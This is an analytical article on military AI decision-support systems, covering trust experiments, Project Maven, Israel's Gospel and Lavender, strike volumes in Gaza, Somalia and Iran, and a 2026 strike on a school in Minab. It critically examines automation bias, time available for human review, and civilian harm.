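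The first two rows of the table come from the paper. The others extend the calculation with estimates that are not in the paper. These estimates assume that half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians).

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds classed as aversion | 229 | 718 |
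| Rounds in which the advice was right | 258 | 796 |
| Rounds in which the participant switched to right advice | 29 | 78 |
| Rounds in which the advice was right and the first answer wrong | 59 | 382 |

Participants could answer only "friend" or "enemy", so they could reject correct advice only by answering wrongly at first and then keeping that answer. For all 229 of the cadets' cases to be rejections, their first answers would have had to be wrong in at least 89 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. It is hard to believe that cadets who got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right then did far worse than chance, even though the practice pictures were easier. In most of the 229 cases, the cadets probably had the right answer from the start and kept it when the AI agreed.

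Under the table's assumptions, cadets rejected correct advice in about half of the cases where they needed it, and civilians in about four fifths. These estimates are sensitive to the assumptions. If civilians improved after practising and got 75 per cent of their first answers right, their share falls to about three fifths. The published counts are therefore not enough to tell whether cadets were less averse than civilians, as the researchers had predicted, or equally averse. The two percentages are probably so similar because about half of the advice was right for both groups, and neither group switched often.

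The finding about wrong advice is better supported. The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are also shares of all rounds, including those with right advice, so they are about half what they should be. Kahn and colleagues avoided this problem by separately analysing 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

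The reason the cadets did better is less clear. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became widespread in between. The researchers argue that a newer civilian sample would behave much the same because the average person still knows little about AI, but they have no such sample to test this. The civilians also came from nine countries, and fewer of them were men. The cadets' practice scores suggest that they were either better at the task or trying harder.

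Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching on AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. In their analysis of wrong advice, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow it, which counts against the idea that AI knowledge protected the cadets. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Their response was sensible given what they had been told, although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

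### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, came closer to a real targeting decision. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes giving participants intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or hold back because of its limitations.

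*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily if human intelligence officers had supplied the information than if an AI system had. The gap was widest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The paper's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), attributes this to "explainable AI" features, which it says led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

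The researchers call the gap algorithmic aversion, but that term fits only if the untested system makes fewer mistakes than human analysts. If it makes more, an officer who doubts it is being prudent. Comparing approval rates can't show whether the participants' doubts were mistaken, because the strikes were hypothetical and have no ground truth.

Shereshevsky also reports finding no evidence of automation bias. Participants did not defer to AI more than to people, but the comparison cannot show whether they deferred too much to both. For example, if officers approved 95 per cent of human-sourced strikes and 90 per cent of AI-sourced ones when only 70 per cent of each deserved approval, the experiment would show aversion to AI, even though the officers approved far too many strikes of both kinds. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

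The effect of extra information is also ambiguous. Participants may have approved more AI-sourced strikes because they could check the reasoning, or because a detailed account sounded more convincing. Distinguishing the two would require an experiment in which some detailed accounts pointed to the wrong target, to test whether the details helped people refuse those strikes.

### Shooting or holding fire

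In the Australian experiment, participants could see the person they were deciding about. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The cadets played a gunner operating a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint. Their orders were to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Civilians in the area also carried guns, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy.

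Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip finish. The researchers varied features such as the stranger's clothes and sex, and whether the stranger held a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips showed boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the orders and international humanitarian law.

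Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the share of correct decisions, but the object the stranger held often did. In one set of clips, cadets made far more mistakes when the object was a camera than when it was a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that cadets who saw the sharper footage decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and 29 per cent with the camera, which means that many of them shot someone holding a camera. These percentages are calculated from the estimates and do not appear in the article.

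Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes over unfamiliar software, especially when the stakes are high. That is worrying when their eyes are unreliable. On these clips, cadets made many mistakes that a correct label might have prevented, and the labels didn't detectably help them.

The missing effect has other possible explanations. The researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The cadets also had to judge intentions, and a label identifying a man's rifle does not show what he plans to do with it. Finally, with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For the camera-and-rifle clips in sharper footage, the 95 per cent confidence interval is consistent with correct labels shifting a fifty-fifty decision as far as roughly 40 or 60 per cent.

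### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers decide whether to buy these systems and how their subordinates should use them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts, in October 2023. It used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent rates descriptions of imaginary systems whose features, such as precision and level of oversight, vary at random. Comparing the ratings shows how much each feature matters without asking respondents to explain their preferences.

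Lushenko (2024) gives an earlier account of his survey work in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*. He varied nine attributes covering how a military uses AI, what results it produces and who oversees it. Officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left some control to people and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Overall they were sceptical. Service members questioned the merits of working with such machines in a hypothetical war against an enemy of similar strength.

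Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. It does show that they distinguish between systems when they have time to compare them. But he defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and a survey records only what people say they would decide. An officer may endorse human control in a questionnaire and still approve most of what the software proposes once it has been right for several weeks. Lushenko also recognises that officers may express the level of trust they think their colleagues and commanders expect.

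### Why the results differ

The four experiments with advice or labels gave people different evidence of their own, which may explain much of the variation.

| Experiment | What participants could see | What the system supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, civilians and cadets | A picture with some features hidden | An answer: friend or enemy |
| Strikes, Israeli personnel | A report about a target | Intelligence in support of a strike |
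| Shooting, Australian cadets | Live-action video of the person | Names of objects on the screen |

Dobos's cadets watched the scene themselves, so the software gave them a second opinion. The Israeli participants couldn't see the target at all and depended on the intelligence they received, so they had more reason to care about who had produced it. In the aircraft experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where one feature was completely hidden. People seem to rely on the system more when they can see less. This is reasonable, but they are also less able to catch its mistakes in those cases.

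The gap between human and AI sources grew with collateral damage, perhaps because an officer needs to be more certain of the target when a strike would hurt more bystanders. Suppose she thinks that human analysts are right 92 per cent of the time and the software 88 per cent. If she needs to be 80 per cent sure, she approves strikes based on either source. If greater expected harm raises this threshold to 90 per cent, she approves only those based on the analysts, even though her opinion of the software hasn't changed.

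High stakes do not always make people hold back, however. Participants who refuse a strike in a written scenario lose nothing, and the target can usually be reconsidered. The gunner in Dobos's experiment was protecting colleagues, who could have died if the gunner waited too long. This may be why so many cadets shot at a person with a camera. People probably guard against whichever mistake seems worse to them, so they may resist a system that recommends a strike more than one that warns of an attack.

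Finally, the experiments measured different things. Kahn and colleagues knew which advice was wrong, so they could count how often people followed it. Shereshevsky and his co-authors compared responses to AI and human sources. Dobos and colleagues measured whether labels changed the share of correct decisions. A group of soldiers could do well on one measure and badly on another, for instance by treating human and AI sources alike but following the mistakes of both.

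### From experiments to operations

Operational cases show that crews can rely too much on automated systems or wrongly reject their output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Faults in the automated identification of aircraft contributed, as did an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite error from 1988, when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In their account, the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. These cases can't show how often either error occurs, because investigators study the disasters and not the thousands of uneventful decisions around them.

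Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, but under conditions that rarely occur in service. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. An army would be unlikely to keep such an unreliable system, and a more reliable one could make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point cadets may have followed little wrong advice partly because they had no chance to get used to the system being right.

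The median cadet also finished the whole survey, including the questions about AI, in 12 minutes. Analysts on a targeting staff may review images for an entire shift, day after day, and after hundreds of images they may no longer think a check is worthwhile. The time limits of 7 and 10 seconds made identification harder, but they did not reproduce fatigue, a queue of waiting targets or pressure from a commander to finish the list. Kahn and colleagues consider reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved targets within seconds probably incorrect. Given these differences, however, such reports would be compatible with the aversion that Israeli personnel showed in the experiment.

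Orders may matter more than an officer's own tendency to trust or distrust machines. A survey participant is free to reject advice, but an officer may have to follow a procedure that requires accepting the system's identification above a certain confidence score. Kahn and colleagues point out that if such a procedure requires more trust than the system warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's leaders, not from automation bias in the operator. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Surveys of individuals would miss this effect because they leave out the superior who sets the rule and the colleague who has already approved the target.

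The surveys also leave out much of what a targeting staff does. In the aircraft task, for example, Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not make errors of omission, because the adviser gave advice on everything they could act on. An analyst using Maven risks missing any vehicle that the system has not drawn a box around.

Participants in the aircraft and strike experiments also knew whether a person or a machine had produced the information, but commanders may not. According to a report carried by the NZ Herald, senior Israeli leaders received documents with no indication of how the intelligence in them had been derived. An officer who doesn't know that software helped to select a target has no reason to apply the extra caution that the Israeli participants showed.

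## More decisions in less time

Researchers set the number of aircraft or strikes each participant judges in an experiment, but in a real operation that number depends partly on the software. A tool that finds more vehicles in the same footage gives its users more vehicles to decide about, so it can change the results of a campaign even if people make each decision as they did before.

A raid in Syria in October 2019 shows this on a small scale. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the raid, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the raid, which targeted Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A labourer named Barakat, on his way home from an olive press, lost his right arm, and the attack killed his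 two friends. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The software made no obvious mistake, since there was a vehicle. But without that detection, the commander might never have had to decide whether to attack.

### Minutes per case and errors per campaign

Simple arithmetic limits how much attention each case can get:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes available / cases

Ten analysts on an eight-hour shift have 4,800 minutes in total. They can spend an average of 48 minutes on each of 100 proposed targets, or 4.8 minutes on each of 1,000. Spending 48 minutes on each of the 1,000 would take 100 analysts or ten shifts. Greater diligence or a different opinion of machines would not change these averages.

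Less time need not mean a worse check, because software can also make checking quicker. But even with equally good checks, more proposals can mean more errors:

errors that pass = proposals × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that reviewers approve every correct proposal.

| | Before the software | With the software, same care | With the software, less care |
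|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 10 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Share of wrong proposals caught | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors that pass | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Correct proposals approved | 90 | 950 | 950 |
| Errors as a share of approvals | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In the last column, the proposals are twice as accurate as before, yet ten times as many errors get through. An inspector examining a random sample of approved strikes would find the new process slightly better than the old one, because errors make up a smaller share of approvals. The increase is visible only in the total number of errors. Reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of the wrong proposals to bring that total back down to one.

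Commanders usually control some of the terms in the first formula. Unless they are under attack, they can often add reviewers, allow more time or shorten the list. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a party that deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets and assessing civilian harm cannot use the lack of time to excuse not taking the precautions the law requires.

### Twenty people and two thousand

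In the best-known claim about Maven and staffing, Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Such a cell handles targets that must be struck before they move or disappear. CSIS and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeat Probasco's claim without adding separate evidence.

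Probasco's claim compares a series of exercises, in which units fired at practice targets, with a war. She does not define "performance" or say who made the comparison. Many of the people her team interviewed had worked on the system, and she does not name them. General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. If "performance" meant the number of targets processed in a given time, the claim gives little information about how many of those targets were right.

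The two headcounts may not cover the same work, either. At least 21 companies helped build the exercise version of Maven, and the figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell. Some of the saving came from better access to data. Probasco explains that without Maven, the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes have no easy access to satellite images and must pass requests by hand. Software could remove much of that work without judging any target.

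Army leaders hope to go much further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a staff of 20 would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision, or 36 seconds per person if two people must review it. A staff of 2,000 would have two hours of staff time for each.

### The first day of the Iran campaign

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. CSIS says Maven helped, and calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not say which earlier operation it is using for comparison. It also cites Manson's book, in which an unnamed intelligence official says computer vision made targeting ten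 times faster and language models added a fivefold increase.

Not all the decisions behind a thousand strikes in a day were made that day. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that Caine called the campaign the culmination of "months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets. He also said that the opening salvos had hit hundreds of preplanned targets.

The later totals fit this account. US forces had struck more than 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, and more than 11,000 after 29 days, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). If these rounded figures are roughly accurate, the second day added only about 250 targets, and the 29-day average was about 380 a day. A list prepared long in advance would produce such a first-day peak. The supply of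 aircraft and missiles could also explain some of the drop.

Maven may still have helped produce the list. Citing two unnamed people, The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets during planning, with coordinates and an order of priority, in a passage that the link blog skybrian reproduces. The Foreign Policy In Focus article on the war claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, but "supported" could mean anything from finding a target to showing it on a map.

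Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop. An outsider would need to know how long officers spent on each proposed target, and how many they rejected, to judge how this speed affected deliberation.

### Gospel and Lavender

The most heated dispute about the volume of AI-supported decisions concerns Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023. Reporters have described two Israeli systems: Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

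The Israeli military boasted that a "target factory" was working around the clock and had completed more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war, or about 440 a day, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Israel struck about 25,000 targets in little more than two months, over four times the number in its earlier Gaza wars, when it used to run out of known targets. These totals do not separate the targets that software proposed from those that analysts found without it.

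The most serious allegations concern Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the main check was whether the person was male. According to Abraham's sources, the military adopted the system's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct.

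If those figures were right, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours of work, which 26 analysts could finish in an eight-hour shift. At an hour per name, the same team would have needed almost six months. With an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, and checking each person's sex would have removed only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It later told The Washington Post that its AI tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

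Later reporting corrected parts of both accounts. The Guardian found a video of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of Hamas through their resemblance to known members, which is hard to reconcile with the military's broad denial. Abraham's Lavender report also distinguished Lavender from Gospel, which readers of earlier coverage could easily confuse, so the 20-second figure should not be applied to the buildings Gospel identified. Before a strike, someone also had to locate the person, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to bystanders, and the 20 seconds did not include that work. Kahn and colleagues doubt that even the approvals took only seconds. Time-stamped review records could show how long they took, but the military has not released them.

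### Restraint without a legal duty

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that approving more targets could lead to much more destruction, even if every target were lawful. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike every lawful target.

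Decision-support systems weaken that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army could then come closer to doing everything the law allows. He thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides are so hostile that moral and practical concerns do little to restrain them.

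The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders apply it to one attack at a time, so it does not stop total civilian deaths from rising with the number of strikes. If each of 1,000 strikes is likely to kill one civilian and each passes the test, the rule permits all of them, although together they would kill about 1,000 civilians, ten times as many as 100 such strikes.

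One of several responses Shereshevsky and Shany consider is a stricter version of this rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either version would limit the extra strikes without banning the software.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would have to define a high-value target, and that defenders might respond by placing more soldiers and equipment among civilians, where the stricter rule would protect them. The proposal also requires a workable definition of a strike that uses decision support. It is unclear whether the stricter rule would apply if software merely displayed a target that an analyst had found by hand. An army that wanted to avoid the rule could claim that its analysts had found every target by hand.

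The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and he leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without these systems or would attack as widely as human staffs could manage. Gaza offers a rough comparison. According to Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond*, Israel already had AI targeting systems during its 2021 operation, which killed about 243 Palestinians. The war that began in 2023 killed vastly more. The systems had probably improved by then, but Israel's aims and the length of the fighting had also changed. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI did not cause the civilian death toll in that war, but amplified existing failures and made them kill people faster.

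### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, published in November 2026 with The Intercept, looked for an effect in real strikes. According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces in Somalia. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the country to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

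| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike.

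The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. The published fractions imply that about 9 strikes (14 per cent) harmed civilians before Maven and about 31 (20 per cent) did after it. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change, calculated from those counts, runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17, so chance alone could explain the difference.

The rise in the number of strikes is too large to dismiss in that way, but other changes could also explain it. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions on strikes. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more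 use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without Maven.

The dates can partly separate the two causes. The looser rules preceded Maven by about nine months, so if strikes and deaths had already jumped by the summer of 2017, before the software was in use, the rules would be the more likely cause. Maven would be a more plausible cause if the rise began only after December. Comparing two-year totals hides when the rise began, because the "before" total combines strikes under both sets of rules.

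The number of strikes also depends strongly on policy, and being able to find targets evidently did not oblige the United States to attack them. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts only 48 US strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's four years in office, when Maven was spreading through the US military, and at least 207 so far in Trump's second term.

The strike records also have problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the collection method may have changed halfway through the "after" period. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions in a campaign that Airwars dates from 2007. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for only four years, so it probably covers a wider set of alleged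 strikes or uses revised records. A critic whose analysis appeared on Hiiraan Online argues that Airwars' broad criteria attribute some strikes by other forces to the United States. This would matter most if those forces became more active between the two periods.

Manson reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. The military has also classified which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in civilian harm. He concludes only that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. The casualty figures support that conclusion, but they can't rule out that the strikes would have killed even more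 people without Maven.

### The case for faster analysis

Maven's defenders argue that faster software gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools his colleagues spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS, which quotes him, says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making the analysis less rigorous or the judgement worse.

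Cukor's figures make this plausible. Suppose a target used to need 100 minutes of work, including 3 minutes of analysis, and software now collects the data instantly. In the same 100 minutes, the analyst can study one target, or 33 targets at the old rate of 3 minutes each. She can also study ten targets for 10 minutes each, which gives her ten times the output and more than three times as long to think about each one. Her commander's demand for targets largely determines which of these happens.

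With more time, staff could also make strikes more precise by checking whether families live in a building, waiting for a target to leave it or choosing a smaller bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people see AI as a way to reduce civilian deaths, while others insist that technology cannot replace professional judgement. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. According to a Lawfare article written after a US strike hit a school in Minab, the fault lies in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not in its use of AI. The author believes the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm.

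There is little public evidence of greater precision. US officials have publicly linked few individual strikes to Maven. The first were the 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria that Schuyler Moore discussed. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes in Iraq, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. One admitted casualty cannot show whether Maven made the strikes safer or more dangerous.

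Armed forces could test the claim with records they could keep themselves. Time stamps would show whether officers spent more minutes on each target after the software arrived. In exercises, examiners could add known mistakes to the target list and count how many the officers caught. To isolate the effect on civilians, researchers could compare similar units under the same rules of engagement, some of which received the software earlier than others, and check whether civilian harm per strike fell in the units that received it first.

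They would also need to compare total harm. If better information lets a force achieve the same military result with fewer strikes, or end a war sooner, both harm per strike and total harm could fall. But if commanders use the time saved to attack more targets, total harm could rise even as harm per strike falls. For example, half the harm per strike with three times as many strikes would mean 50% more total harm.

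## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the country's south. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US targeting records still listed it as military. A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces had hit the school because of a targeting mistake, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

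The Pentagon had not published its full inquiry by late November 2026. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). On 22 November, after the elections, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026) relayed a report from The Atlantic that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and some of their accounts conflict.

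Reported death tolls differ. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission put the toll at 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media had earlier reported a higher toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, which CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* repeated.

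### The school and the 2019 note

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) used satellite images to date changes at the site. A wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, the school had separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school may still have had ties to the IRGC's navy, but experts told the Post that being beside a base, or even inside one, did not make it a lawful target.

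In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that the tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Someone had to copy the analyst's finding into MIDB by hand to correct the target record, but nobody did, although staff reviewed the building several times. The tool and MIDB therefore held contradictory descriptions of the site, and no system compared them.

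It isn't known whether the analyst realised that the tool was unlinked, or told anyone else. It also isn't clear who was responsible for correcting the site's entry. Each site in the database is assigned to an agency that must keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that for this site the agency was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database. Each could easily have thought the other was keeping the entry up to date.

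Old photographs are only part of the explanation. According to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites, the military used imagery that was seven years old. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already in place. An analyst could have found signs of civilian use in them, but would have had no reason to look if they only wanted to confirm that the building on file was still standing.

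### From the target list to the strike

Officials disagree about how the school came to be on the target list. One told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it for attack. Another said an arms depot in the same area was among the targets, but did not know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building or planners had mistaken the school for the depot. If a planner meant to hit the depot but entered the wrong coordinates, someone needed to check the coordinates, and updating the school's record might not have helped. Bloomberg later reported that military records still labelled the school itself as an IRGC facility, which supports the explanation that it was misclassified.

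Maven's role is also uncertain. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said the system recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. But planners had been building target lists for Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on one. Maven may only have ranked an entry that people had made years before. The preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

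The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, says that staff then had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets because negotiations had collapsed. The site passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who prepare targets for attack), lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm might have questioned the classification, but the Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

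Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the three said that senior commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists, according to Common Dreams. The published accounts do not establish whether the school's own entry carried an alert, or whether this platform was part of Maven.

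It is also not known who approved the target. A three-star commander usually approves targets, though a sensitive one may need higher approval. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. The school was already telephoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The UN mission counted two cruise missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three.

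### Expecting Maven to notice

Some military personnel expected Maven to find outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a proposed target, according to Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. Palantir says this was not Maven's job. Outlook India quotes the company as saying it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, some personnel were relying on a check that Maven did not perform.

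That belief could make a conscientious person check less. Suppose 50 records on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and checking a record properly takes half an hour. A reviewer who thinks the software has already removed 49 of the 50 expects to find one error in 500 hours. If the software has removed none, the same 500 hours could turn up all 50. The reviewer has then underestimated what an hour of checking could find by a factor of fifty, and with a deadline approaching will probably spend the time on something else.

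This would be automation bias by omission. Participants in laboratory experiments usually overestimate how well a system does its task, but these reviewers would have been wrong about what the task was. Telling them Maven's accuracy at detecting vehicles would not have corrected the mistake, because they needed to know which checks it did not perform.

The alerts that CNN described may have added to the confusion. A program can calculate a record's age from its date, but it needs new evidence, such as a new photograph, a public map or the 2019 note, to detect that a building has become a school. Staff who knew that the software checked the age of records might have assumed that it also checked whether a building's use had changed. And if many targets had old records, as Rutgers law professor Adil Haque said after CNN's report, age warnings would have been common and would not have singled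 out the school.

Adding human reviewers does little to solve this problem if they all start from the same entry. Suppose each of the five groups who saw the target would catch 60 per cent of wrong records by doing its own research. If their errors were independent, only about 1 per cent of wrong records would get past all five (0.4⁵). If all five used the same sources, they would miss the same records, and 40 per cent would get through. The file would show five approvals in both cases, so a commander reading it could not tell whether the checks had been independent.

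### Rival explanations

Pentagon investigators concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

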